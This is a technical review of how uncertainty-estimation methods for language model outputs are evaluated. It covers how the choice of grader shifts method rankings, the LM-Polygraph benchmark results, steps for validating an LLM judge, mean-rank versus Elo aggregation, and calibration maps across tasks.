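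The ranking of the methods changed with the correctness function, and sequence probability, perplexity and supervised probes moved a lot. Answer length did well as an uncertainty score when answers were graded by word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when LLMs judged them. The uncertainty score from maximum sequence probability (MSP) also tends to rise with length, so a grader that penalises long answers similarly inflates MSP's measured performance. Santilli and colleagues suggest that this may explain MSP's high rank in the first paper on LM-Polygraph.

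Four people marked each of 450 answers, 150 from each of TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, so that the automatic graders could be compared with human judgement. The prompted LLM judge and AlignScore agreed best with the annotators, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. For ordinary ROUGE-L and one kind of embedding similarity, agreement depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold differed between datasets. A poor threshold could give nearly every answer the same mark.

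Supervised probes have another way to benefit from a grader's mistakes. A probe trained on ROUGE-L marks learns to predict those marks, including the mistakes. If ROUGE-L also grades the test, the probe has an advantage over methods that were not trained on those marks.

Answer length can be a useful sign of uncertainty, though. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that a model may write more when it doesn't know the answer. In their tests, answer length was among the three best of 14 methods 31% of the time, even when they averaged the results from many LLM judges. Removing every link between length and uncertainty could therefore remove useful information. The link is misleading when it comes from a grader that marks right answers down for being long.

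### Choosing the grader to suit the method

Ielanskyi and colleagues also measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing a favourable grader. For each uncertainty method, they looked for the correctness function and settings that gave it the best rank. The table shows how often some of the 14 methods reached the top three on question answering.

| Method | Average over LLM judges | Grader chosen to suit the method |
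|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| MSP | 38% | 69% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| TokenSAR | 6% | 6% |

Changing the grader can move MSP from well behind length-normalised semantic entropy to slightly ahead of it. A researcher can favour one method unintentionally by copying the grader from an earlier paper in which a similar method did well. Naming the grader before running the comparison prevents researchers from picking one based on the results, but the chosen grader may still favour one method.

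Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using several LLM judges with different prompts and from different model families. They calculate the AUROC separately with each judge's marks and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04, which gives a 95% range of about 0.08 either way. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten helped little further. All the judging in their study cost about $40, since each judge wrote only a few tokens per answer.

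The standard deviation halved partly because of how they measured it. They drew results at random, with replacement, from a pool of up to 14 judge results, and the standard deviation of an average of n such draws always falls by a factor of √n. Averaging makes a result depend less on the choice of judge, but it doesn't remove mistakes that all the judges share.

A faulty reference can cause such a mistake. Ielanskyi and colleagues read the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. The answer is Donald Sutherland, but the accepted answers include "County of Sutherland" and other names for a district in Scotland. Another asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and its reference is "(Wild) at" instead of "wild cat". Checking the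 questions on which judges disagree is therefore a useful way to find bad references, but it misses those that mislead every judge in the same way.

### How often researchers check their graders

Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published between 2020 and March 2026 by the Association for Computational Linguistics. LLM judges were the most common graders, in 26 papers, followed by word overlap in 19 and exact or approximate matching in 14. Some papers used more than one type. Only six used human marks. The other 61, or 91%, left the grading to a program, though this count includes seven papers whose grader Ilia and Aziz couldn't identify. Only 14 of the 61 checked the program's marks against human marks.

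They then tested how an unchecked grader can affect the ranking of uncertainty methods. Four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answered 100 questions from TriviaQA, 100 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and 100 unambiguous ones. One author marked the answers by hand. The researchers ranked seven uncertainty methods by AUROC using these marks, then again using each automatic grader's marks.

They rated the graders by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted. An F1 above 0.7 counted as good and one below 0.3 as bad. For Llama 8B on TriviaQA, exact match was bad and ROUGE-L with the common threshold of 0.3 was in between. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 and both LLM judges were good.

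The method that was best by human marks had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 with good graders in all 12 combinations of model and question set. With bad graders, its average rank was between 4.4 and 6.4 in nine of the 12. It stayed near the top in the other three, where it was sequence probability, with or without length normalisation.

The results for Qwen 7B on TriviaQA are among the most extreme. Semantic confidence is the share of sampled answers that don't contradict the graded one. The last three columns are averages over the graders in each group.

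| Method | Rank by human marks | AUROC, human marks | Good graders | Medium graders | Bad graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic confidence | 1 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Log-probability per token | 4 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Entropy without grouping | 7 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

A bad grader can make the worst uncertainty method look almost perfect. When a question asks for a name, exact match accepts only the name itself. A model that answers with just the name probably does so in most of its samples, so their entropy is low. Full sentences vary more from sample to sample, which raises the entropy. Entropy may therefore predict very well which answers have the form that the grader accepts.

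Ilia and Aziz conclude that grading mistakes lower the scores of the most informative methods most. Random mistakes would produce part of this pattern, because they reduce an AUROC of 0.92 more than one of 0.69. Choosing the best of seven methods on only 100 answers also tends to pick one that was lucky with those answers. If half the answers are right, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.045, so it is uncertain which method is "truly best". But neither effect could plausibly raise an AUROC from 0.67 to 0.96.

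### How far to trust an LLM judge

Santilli and colleagues recommend LLM judges where possible, and *The Illusion of Progress* uses one for its main tests. Ilia and Aziz's results also favour LLM judges over exact match, but they show that agreement with people isn't enough to make a grader reliable, since graders with F1 scores between 0.8 and 0.9 still differed in how well they reproduced the human ranking of the methods. For Llama 8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of verbalised confidence fell from 0.92 to an average of 0.81 even with the good graders.

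F1 depends on how many mistakes a grader makes, but not on the uncertainty of the outputs it misgrades. Suppose two graders each mark ten right answers wrong. If the first grader's ten all have high uncertainty, the uncertainty method being tested will score too high because it appears to have detected ten errors, while it will score too low if the second grader's ten all have low uncertainty, because it appears to have missed them. In Ilia and Aziz's plots for Llama 8B, the GPT-5.4-mini judge's mistakes seemed to hurt the score of sequence probability more than the mistakes of ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1, but ROUGE-L's mistakes seemed to hurt verbalised confidence more.

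Santilli and colleagues add that a judge's mistakes are likely to correlate with the uncertainty score if the same model produces both the judgements and the score. They also suggest that the same features of writing style might affect both a judge and a verbalised confidence score. An LLM judge from a different model family is therefore a sensible default for short answers, but it still needs checking with the methods being compared.

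Human marks also depend on rules. Ilia and Aziz's annotators accepted any answer that contained a reference answer, and usually did not check its other claims. They would have accepted "Jack Higgins wrote it in 1965", although the novel came out in 1975. If the model is unsure of the year, MSP may rise for a good reason and still score worse, because the answer is marked correct. Two annotators following these rules agreed well on TriviaQA, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and less well on ambiguous questions, at 0.75.

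### Tasks that need no judge

Researchers can avoid judges by choosing tasks with exact checks. Ielanskyi and colleagues used COLLIE, where a program checks whether the output meets the requirements, and BigCodeBench, where Python code has to pass a set of tests. They also tried two checks that don't require marking answers as correct or incorrect. One tests whether uncertainty is higher for questions that have no answer, and the other tests whether it rises as a program shuffles more of the words in a CoQA passage. An uncertainty score can pass both checks and still miss ordinary factual errors.

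Exact checks can also work for long outputs. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) use a program to generate tasks that each have one possible answer. In one task, the model multiplies two matrices, and each number in the result is marked separately. They can generate as many new problems as they need, so a model can't have memorised the answers. In tests of more than 50 models, confidence often failed to distinguish correct individual items from incorrect ones, even when it was informative about whole lines.

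Even an exact check requires some decisions. If a model leaves out one number, every later number moves up a place, and a strict comparison by position marks them all wrong. Amit and colleagues therefore also tried an algorithm that lines up the two sequences before comparing them. Their results may not apply to very different tasks, since the ranking of confidence measures on their tasks agreed much better with the ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, than with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

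Another way to get exact marks is to turn a writing task into a multiple-choice question. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, did this for five tasks, including summarisation, with 10,000 questions each. They chose this format because the randomness of generated text makes uncertainty hard to measure reproducibly. For summarisation, they took news articles with two candidate summaries each and added two summaries from other questions, plus "I don't know" and "None of the above", to make six options.

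The model gives each option letter a probability, and the marking is exact. Ye and colleagues use conformal prediction to turn the probabilities into a set of plausible options. In the simpler of their two versions, they use a calibration set of questions with known answers to find a cutoff that the right option's probability meets about 90% of the time. For a new question, they keep every option that meets the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.15, they would keep two options if the model gave the six options probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, but only one if it gave the first option 0.90. They measure uncertainty by the average size of these sets.

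They found that a model with higher accuracy could have larger sets, meaning it was less certain. But a model choosing a summary doesn't have to decide which facts to include, as it would when writing one, and a summary of a different article is easy to rule out. The test also removes the differences in length and wording that make uncertainty hard to measure in generated text. Amit and colleagues object that such tests measure confidence in ready-made choices instead of in the text a model writes. Multiple choice is a reasonable way to compare how certain models are about given options, but it can't show whether MSP or semantic entropy would detect a bad summary.

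### How to validate a judge

A judge can agree well with people and still rank uncertainty methods badly, so the check has to include the methods themselves.

1. Write the marking rules before looking at any uncertainty scores. Decide what to do with refusals, partly right answers, lists of several answers and false details beside a right answer. Give the judge and the human annotators the same rules.

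2. Run the judge on all the outputs, then draw a sample for people to mark from both of its groups. If the judge marks 1,640 outputs right and 360 wrong, take 200 from each. A purely random sample of 400 would contain only about 72 outputs marked wrong, which is where an accurate model's results are most fragile. In later calculations, count each sampled output marked right 8.2 times and each one marked wrong 1.8 times, to restore the original proportions.

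3. Have two people mark the sample without seeing the judge's marks or the uncertainty scores. Report how often they agree, and settle the disagreements before going on. Repeat this for each model and dataset, because a judge that works on short answers from one model may fail on long answers from another.

4. Calculate a and b from the human marks. If a + b − 1 is far below 1, the judge hides much of the difference between methods even if its mistakes are random.

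5. Calculate each method's AUROC twice on the same sample, once with the human marks and once with the judge's. Compare the second result with the one the formula for random mistakes predicts. If a + b − 1 is 0.8, a method with a human-marked AUROC of 0.80 should get 0.74 from the judge. If it gets 0.79, the judge's mistakes have favoured it by 0.05. Use the bootstrap to see whether a gap of this size could be chance.

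6. Add answer length to the comparison as if it were an uncertainty method. If it does much better with the judge's marks than with the human ones, the judge probably penalises long right answers. Then take the outputs that people marked right and compare the uncertainty scores of those the judge accepted with those it rejected. A clear difference shows which methods gain or lose from its mistakes. Do the same for the outputs that people marked wrong.

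7. If the judge favours a method, change its prompt or add judges from other model families, and check the new set-up on freshly marked outputs. Read the answers on which the judges disagree, and correct or remove faulty references for all methods at once.

8. If the judge and the annotators still put the leading methods in a different order, base the ranking on the human marks and report their standard errors. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers in a simple random sample, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02. The weights in step 2 change this, so use the bootstrap there, drawing separately from the outputs the judge marked right and those it marked wrong. If the leading methods are too close to separate, report a tie or mark more outputs.

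## Comparing methods across the tasks

No uncertainty method performs best on every task. The LM-Polygraph benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues tests methods on TriviaQA, CoQA, WMT and XSum with the same models and code, so it shows how much a method's ranking can change between tasks. With Mistral 7B, mean token entropy beats MSP, semantic entropy, SAR and DegMat on German–English translation, but on summarisation it can do worse than random rejection.

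### The LM-Polygraph results

Vashurin and colleagues ran 28 methods on Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. Both were base models, which have not learned to follow instructions, so the prompts were texts for the model to continue. The tests covered the four familiar kinds of dataset, plus multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

A program marked the MMLU and GSM8K answers right or wrong. AlignScore graded the TriviaQA and CoQA answers, AlignScore and COMET graded the translations, and AlignScore and ROUGE-L graded the summaries. In question answering, AlignScore checked whether the model's answer supports the reference, so extra words lower the score little, as with ROUGE-L recall.

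The table gives the PRR up to 50% rejection for Mistral 7B. DegMat is the version that compares samples with an entailment model.

| Method | TriviaQA | CoQA | WMT19, COMET | WMT19, AlignScore | XSum, ROUGE-L | XSum, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.07 | −0.33 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
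| SAR | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| DegMat | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

Most values in the published tables have a reported error of about 0.01, but the sampling error is probably larger. An AUROC computed from 2,000 questions has a standard error of at least 0.01, and the PRR scale is about twice as wide. A lead of 0.02 on one dataset, such as DegMat's over MSP on CoQA, could easily be due to chance.

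The best scores are about 0.67 on TriviaQA and 0.35 on CoQA. Mistral's average grade is similar on the two datasets (0.74 and 0.79), so the number of errors explains little of this gap. More likely causes, discussed in earlier sections, are that CoQA samples vary less in meaning even when the answer is wrong and that automatic graders mismark more CoQA answers.

The gap would also matter little to the app's users, who would see answers of about the same quality in both cases. If every grade were 0 or 1, perfect rejection on TriviaQA would raise the accuracy of the kept answers from 0.74 to 0.93, averaged over all rejection rates up to half. DegMat achieves 67% of that gain and reaches 0.86. On CoQA, perfect rejection would raise accuracy from 0.79 to 0.95, and DegMat reaches 0.85 with 35% of the gain.

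How the methods rank also depends on the model. On WMT19 with COMET, mean token entropy scores higher than MSP for Mistral (0.51 to 0.45) but lower for Stable LM (0.42 to 0.50).

A separate part of the benchmark scores single claims in biographies of 100 people, with GPT-4 as the fact-checker. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) did best. For each token, it divides the probability of the options that keep the claim's meaning by the probability of those that either keep or contradict it. If the model wrote "Tuesday" with probability 0.5, and the alternatives were "Monday" at 0.1 and the unrelated continuation "a" at 0.4, the result is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. The claim's confidence is the product of these values. Across five combinations of model and language, CCP's AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.74 and MSP's from 0.51 to 0.65, though P(True) matched CCP in Chinese.

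### Does output length decide the winner?

Vashurin and colleagues also sorted the outputs into seven groups by length in characters, combining results from all the datasets and both models. They graded the outputs with AlignScore.

| Length in characters | MSP | Semantic entropy | SAR | DegMat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
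| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

MSP's PRR falls from 0.71 on the shortest outputs to 0.26 on the longest, while DegMat's is almost the same on both. Vashurin and colleagues therefore recommend token probabilities for short answers, where they take much less compute, and sample-diversity methods for longer outputs. A plausible explanation for MSP's decline is that its scores tend to rise with length even when the output is good.

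But the length groups contain different tasks, which probably explains part of the pattern. DegMat's PRR is 0.77 and 0.78 on outputs of 86 to 210 characters, but its PRR with AlignScore is at most 0.31 on each translation or summarisation dataset. Averaging such low values can't produce 0.78, so the calculation almost certainly pooled outputs from different tasks and ranked them together.

Pooling outputs from different tasks rewards a method for telling the tasks apart. Translations and XSum summaries are about equally long, but the translations have an average AlignScore above 0.8 and the summaries below 0.1. If a group had 100 translations, all graded 0.85, and 100 summaries, all graded 0.05, a method that gave every summary a higher uncertainty score than every translation would get a PRR of 1, even if its scores didn't distinguish better translations from worse ones or better summaries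 from worse ones. DegMat may come close to this ranking because there are more ways to summarise an article than to translate a sentence.

On GSM8K, whose worked solutions are the longest outputs in the benchmark, MSP beats DegMat for both models, by 0.47 to 0.34 for Mistral and 0.35 to 0.27 for Stable LM. One likely reason is that two solutions can reach the same number by different steps, so comparing the full texts makes a correct answer look uncertain. Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that MSP did well on the longer outputs of code generation.

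Output length alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing a method. MSP is hard to beat on very short answers, but its decline on long ones may come largely from the mix of tasks. Grouping outputs by length within each dataset would separate the effect of length from that of task.

### DegMat and AlignScore may share a bias

On Mistral's WMT19 translations, MSP scores higher than DegMat (0.45 to 0.34) when COMET is used to score the translations, but lower (0.12 to 0.29) when AlignScore is used. The same reversal occurs for both models on both WMT sets.

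A possible explanation is that DegMat and AlignScore make similar mistakes. Both rely on models that judge entailment, DegMat to compare samples and AlignScore to compare the translation with the reference. Suppose a sentence contains an idiom that such models handle badly. The samples then look inconsistent, so DegMat's uncertainty is high. The translation also seems to disagree with the reference, so AlignScore's grade is low. The evaluation then counts DegMat's high uncertainty as correct, even though the translation may be good.

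This is an inference, since Vashurin and colleagues did not test it, but their tables contain some evidence. They also ran DegMat with word overlap in place of entailment:

| Method, Mistral on WMT19 | How it compares samples | COMET | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| DegMat | entailment probability | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| DegMat | shared words | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Semantic entropy | entailment, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.15 |
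| MSP | – | 0.45 | 0.12 |

When DegMat uses word overlap instead of entailment probabilities, it loses its whole advantage over MSP under AlignScore and nearly catches up with MSP under COMET. The advantage therefore comes from the entailment probabilities, not from DegMat's formula. The benchmark's other two graph methods show the same pattern.

DegMat's lead could also be genuine, because entailment models are good at detecting a missing "not" and AlignScore may penalise such errors more than COMET does. COMET could also be biased in the other direction, because it was trained on human ratings and may give higher scores to the common, fluent wording that gets a high sequence probability. Human ratings of the same translations could show which of these explanations is right.

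AlignScore stood apart in question answering as well. When Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked uncertainty methods by the results from each grader, AlignScore's ranking always clustered separately from those of the LLM judges and the word-overlap measures. They used AlignScore's smaller model with default settings and think that adjustments might bring its ranking closer to the others.

### What a ranking of bad summaries measures

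On XSum, the average AlignScore was 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral. Almost every summary failed by this standard, so the XSum columns mostly measure how well the methods rank bad outputs against each other.

Rejection can add very little to the average grade. If an app drops half of its summaries, the average grade of the rest can at most double, because their total grade can't exceed that of the whole set. For Mistral, that would be an increase from 0.07 to 0.14. Averaged over all rejection rates up to half, the grade can't exceed 0.097 even with perfect rejection. DegMat has the highest PRR of the five methods, 0.30, but this raises the average from 0.07 to at most 0.078, so an app that used it would still show mostly bad summaries.

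The grades are probably low for two reasons. A base model with no worked examples may continue the article or copy from it instead of summarising. The references also contain facts that the articles lack, so even a faithful summary can disagree with its reference. In either case, a method could do well by recognising which outputs look like a BBC opening sentence, even if it were poor at detecting invented facts in competent summaries.

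Copying could also explain the strongly negative results, because a model that repeats the article word for word assigns high probability to the next token. With AlignScore, mean token entropy has a PRR of −0.33 for Mistral and −0.41 for Stable LM, so the outputs with the lowest entropy tended to score worst.

ROUGE-L gives another odd result for conditional pointwise mutual information, a method that adjusts the token probabilities for how likely the same words would be without the article. For Stable LM on XSum, the method's PRR is 0.61 with ROUGE-L, far above any other method's, but 0.04 with AlignScore. On translation, it does worse than random rejection. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that the choice of ROUGE-L explains the high XSum score.

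### Mean PRR, mean rank and Elo

Papers often reduce a table like this to one number per method. The mean PRR averages a method's scores across the tasks, and the mean rank averages its position on each task, with 1 as the best. The method with the best mean PRR can differ from the one with the best mean rank.

The example below uses real PRRs for Mistral. The last two columns give each method's mean rank, first among only DegMat and MSP and then among all four methods.

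| Method | TriviaQA | CoQA | WMT19, COMET | Mean PRR | Mean rank, two methods | Mean rank, four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DegMat | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| MSP | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.42 | – | 2.67 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.38 | – | 3.67 |

When only DegMat and MSP are compared, MSP has the better mean PRR because it wins by a large margin on translation, while DegMat has the better mean rank because it wins narrowly on the other two tasks.

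Adding the other two methods reverses the order of DegMat and MSP by mean rank, so MSP now leads. The added methods are worse than MSP on every task, but both beat DegMat on WMT19, where it drops to fourth place. The scores of DegMat and MSP haven't changed. This is a practical problem in the benchmark because eight of its 28 methods compare the same samples in slightly different ways. A method that loses to one of them on some task will often lose to several and drop many places.

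In the full results, the best method by mean rank also differs from the best by mean PRR. On the four question answering datasets with Stable LM, lexical similarity, which measures the average word overlap between samples, has the best mean rank (6.25). MSP and CCP have the best mean PRR, at 0.43 against 0.42 for lexical similarity.

One extreme value can dominate mean PRR. For Stable LM, conditional pointwise mutual information has a mean PRR of 0.03 over the six generation columns, but the mean would be −0.08 without the 0.61 from XSum with ROUGE-L. Four of those six columns are for translation and two are for summarisation, so a "generation" average mostly reflects translation.

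Ielanskyi and colleagues propose Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rate players. Every method starts at 1,000 points. A program repeatedly picks one combination of dataset and model and two methods, and the method with the higher AUROC there wins the game. If a method is d points ahead of its opponent, the formula expects it to win with probability

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

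and after the game its rating changes by

2 × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Between two methods at 1,000, the winner goes to 1,001 and the loser to 999. A method that is 400 points ahead should win ten games for every one it loses, so it gains only 0.18 for a win and drops 1.82 for a loss. Ielanskyi and colleagues played 100,000 games and averaged the ratings over the last 1,000.

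The ratings have a clear meaning as odds, and they can link methods that researchers tested on different, partly overlapping sets of tasks. Mean ranks don't handle such gaps well. But when every method runs on every task, Elo should put the methods in the same order as mean rank. Ratings settle where expected wins equal actual wins, so the method that wins more often ends up higher, and the share of games a method wins is

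(number of methods − mean rank) / (number of methods − 1)

Elo ratings also depend on which other methods are included, and they count a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.3. When only DegMat and MSP are compared, DegMat wins two games out of three and is rated about 120 points higher. When all four methods are compared, MSP is rated higher because it wins 78% of its games and DegMat wins 67%.

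An Elo rating also depends on which experiments the program can draw. Ielanskyi and colleagues list 12 combinations of question answering dataset and model. Five use CoQA and five use SQuAD, which both supply a passage with the question, and two use TriviaQA. If the program draws the combinations equally often, the question answering ratings mostly reflect how well methods do on questions about a passage.

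They calculated separate ratings for question answering, code and text with exact requirements, which are more useful than the overall rating. They found no method that suits all tasks, and simple methods were competitive in many settings, especially outside question answering. Dividing by length made results worse in nearly every setting. They also found that all methods did poorly on base models, but Vashurin and colleagues found that DegMat did better on the base version of Mistral than on the instruction-tuned version, with PRRs on TriviaQA of 0.67 and 0.52.

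### Which findings hold for newer models

Two comparisons from 2026 test some of these results on newer models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* ran four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5-mini, on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, with five samples per question. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models.

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA |
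|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| DegMat | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Verbalised confidence, one response | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Verbalised probabilities for several answers, one response | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Verbalised probabilities for several answers, five responses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

DegMat's lead over semantic entropy is small but has been unusually consistent. DegMat is ahead in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and it was also ahead on TriviaQA and CoQA for both models in the LM-Polygraph benchmark.

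The large gap between TriviaQA and CoQA has mostly disappeared. DegMat's AUROC is still higher on TriviaQA than on CoQA for Qwen3-4B (0.84 and 0.78), but it is lower for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.72 and 0.81). Both the judge and the models have changed, so the cause is unclear. The CoQA results for strong models are also imprecise. GPT-5-mini got about 95% of the questions right, leaving only about 25 errors, so its AUROC has a standard error of 0.04 to 0.06.

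Self-assessment has changed the most. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, P(True) had a PRR of −0.12 on TriviaQA with the base version of Mistral. Vashurin and colleagues also tested verbalised confidence on GPT-4o-mini, where it beat DegMat on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU (up to 0.44 against 0.30) but not on TriviaQA or CoQA. In the 2026 results, the best verbalised method asks for several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1, including one for "none of the above". With a single response, it roughly matches DegMat, which needs several. With five responses combined, it beats DegMat in 10 of the 12 combinations. The combined version sometimes picks a different final answer, so the two methods aren't judged on exactly the same outputs, but their average accuracy differs by less than one percentage point.

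That comparison leaves out MSP and all other methods that need token probabilities. Ou and colleagues include them, testing on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models that answer without writing out their reasoning. In their overall ranking, MSP comes just below DegMat and a related eigenvalue-based method, and above the self-assessment methods. This fits the LM-Polygraph results, in which MSP was a strong baseline and DegMat was often a little better.

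Despite its overall ranking, DegMat isn't first by AUROC on any of the three datasets for Qwen3-1.7B. On TriviaQA, its 0.70 is slightly behind perplexity (0.71) and BSDetector (0.72), which combines agreement between samples with the model's own assessment of its answer. On HumanEval, perplexity scores 0.64 and DegMat 0.55, each with an error of about 0.04.

Ou and colleagues rank methods by their average over seven measures. Three of these measure calibration, so the average reflects more than how well a method orders outputs. Two others, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve and the area under the risk-coverage curve, add up to almost exactly 100 points in every row for this model, so the average counts the same information twice.

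Results for the three methods that use the model's own judgement again depended on the model. They were 4% to 16% better on Qwen3 than on Llama 3.2, and 7% to 10% better on the larger model of each family than on the smaller one. A poor result for P(True) on a small model is therefore weak evidence that it would do poorly on a large one.

Ou and colleagues also had models write out their reasoning before answering. They report that this affects how well the methods work, although they still name DegMat and its relative as the best overall. The setting matters in mathematics because an uncertainty method can't be tested properly on a task that the model almost never gets right. Without reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B failed nearly all of GSM8K, and MSP did no better than guessing. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, where the prompts contain worked solutions, Mistral got 38% right and MSP had a PRR of 0.47,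 well above random rejection. The models also differ, which may explain part of the gap.

### How to read a results table

1. Find the average quality of the outputs before looking at any method. If it is close to 0 or 1, work out how much perfect rejection could gain. A high PRR on a negligible gain is no reason to use a method.

2. Compare methods within a column. DegMat's 0.35 on CoQA and 0.34 on WMT19 come from different graders and different kinds of error, so their similarity means nothing.

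3. Look for a second grader on the same outputs. If the winner changes, check whether the grader and the winning method use the same kind of model, and trust human ratings over both.

4. Check that MSP is in the table. It needs only one output, so a method that draws ten samples should beat it by enough to justify the cost. On TriviaQA with Mistral, DegMat's lead is 0.04.

5. Treat small leads as ties unless the paper tests the difference on the same outputs. A lead of 0.02 that recurs on ten datasets is better evidence than a lead of 0.05 on one.

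6. Recalculate any overall average with one vote per task. Merge columns that grade the same outputs twice, and drop measures that repeat each other. Then remove the near-copies of each method and see whether the mean ranks change.

7. Be suspicious when a pooled result is much better than the result on each dataset. The method may be recognising the task.

8. If one column resembles the intended use, in task, type of model and prompt, give it more weight than the average. A developer with a translation app has no use for a method's rank on trivia.

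## Why a score calibrated on one task misleads on another

A calibration map converts a raw uncertainty score into a confidence between 0 and 1. Researchers usually fit the map on graded outputs from one task. On another task, the same score can correspond to a very different chance of being right, even if the method still ranks outputs well.

### How to fit a calibration map

Suppose a model has answered a calibration set of trivia questions, and each answer's uncertainty score is −ln P, where P is the sequence probability. The scores range from 0.1 to 4.1. A new answer scores 1.1, so its P is 0.33. The table uses invented data to show the confidence that six maps would give this answer. In the table, logit(P) is ln(P / (1 − P)), and its inverse is σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

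| Map | Rule | Confidence | Needs grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear scaling | (highest score − score) / (highest − lowest) = 3.0 / 4.0 | 0.75 | no |
| Quantile scaling | 1 − share of calibration answers with this score or a lower one = 1 − 0.40 | 0.60 | no |
| Temperature scaling | σ(logit(P) / T), with T = 2 | 0.41 | yes |
| Platt scaling | σ(a × logit(P) + b), with a = 0.5 and b = 1.2 | 0.70 | yes |
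| Binning | accuracy of calibration answers with similar scores = 14/20 | 0.70 | yes |
| Isotonic regression | best-fitting curve that never rises with uncertainty | 0.65 | yes |

Linear and quantile scaling ignore accuracy. On the calibration set, quantile scaling gives an average confidence of about 0.5 whether the model got 20% or 90% of the answers right. Linear scaling assumes accuracy falls in a straight line from the least to the most uncertain answer, so a single extreme score can shift every other answer's confidence.

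Fitting temperature or Platt scaling means finding the parameters that minimise the log loss, which is −ln(confidence) for a right answer and −ln(1 − confidence) for a wrong one. Temperature scaling can move a confidence towards or away from 0.5 but not across it, so it can't raise 0.33 above 0.5, even though 70% of the answers with similar scores were right. Platt scaling can, because its parameter b shifts all the confidences in the same direction. But it still assumes that the log-odds of being right are a linear function of logit(P).

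Binning assumes only that accuracy is about the same throughout each bin, but an accuracy estimated from 20 answers has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A bin with higher uncertainty can also be more accurate than its neighbour, which changes the ranking. When Vashurin and colleagues applied binning to outputs from all their tasks together, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of a method that counts distinct meanings fell by 0.375.

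Isotonic regression prevents such reversals by merging neighbouring groups that are out of order. If 14 of the 20 answers in this group were right, but only 12 of the 20 with slightly lower uncertainty, all 40 get an estimated probability of 0.65 of being right. The only assumption about the score is that quality never improves as uncertainty rises.

### Keeping the method, the threshold or the map

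Someone who moves from trivia to translation might keep only the method, such as DegMat, and reset everything else. This works if DegMat also ranks good translations ahead of bad ones. Keeping the rejection threshold also requires the threshold to fall at a useful point among the new scores. Keeping the map from scores to confidences requires the most, because every confidence has to match the accuracy on the new task.

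A good AUROC on the new task supports only the choice of method, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

A threshold also has to be set for a particular calibration map. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had language models state the probability that another model's answer was right, and accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.5. When they applied a Platt map fitted on other tasks and kept the same threshold, the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, because the map mainly moved scores below 0.5.

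### Scale: longer outputs get lower probabilities

Suppose a model gives every token a probability of 0.95. A 4-token answer, a typical reference length for TriviaQA, then has a sequence probability of 0.81, and a 33-token translation, a typical length for WMT, has one of 0.18. A threshold of 0.5 accepts the answer and rejects the translation, although every token has the same probability. At this token probability, the threshold rejects every output of 14 tokens or more.

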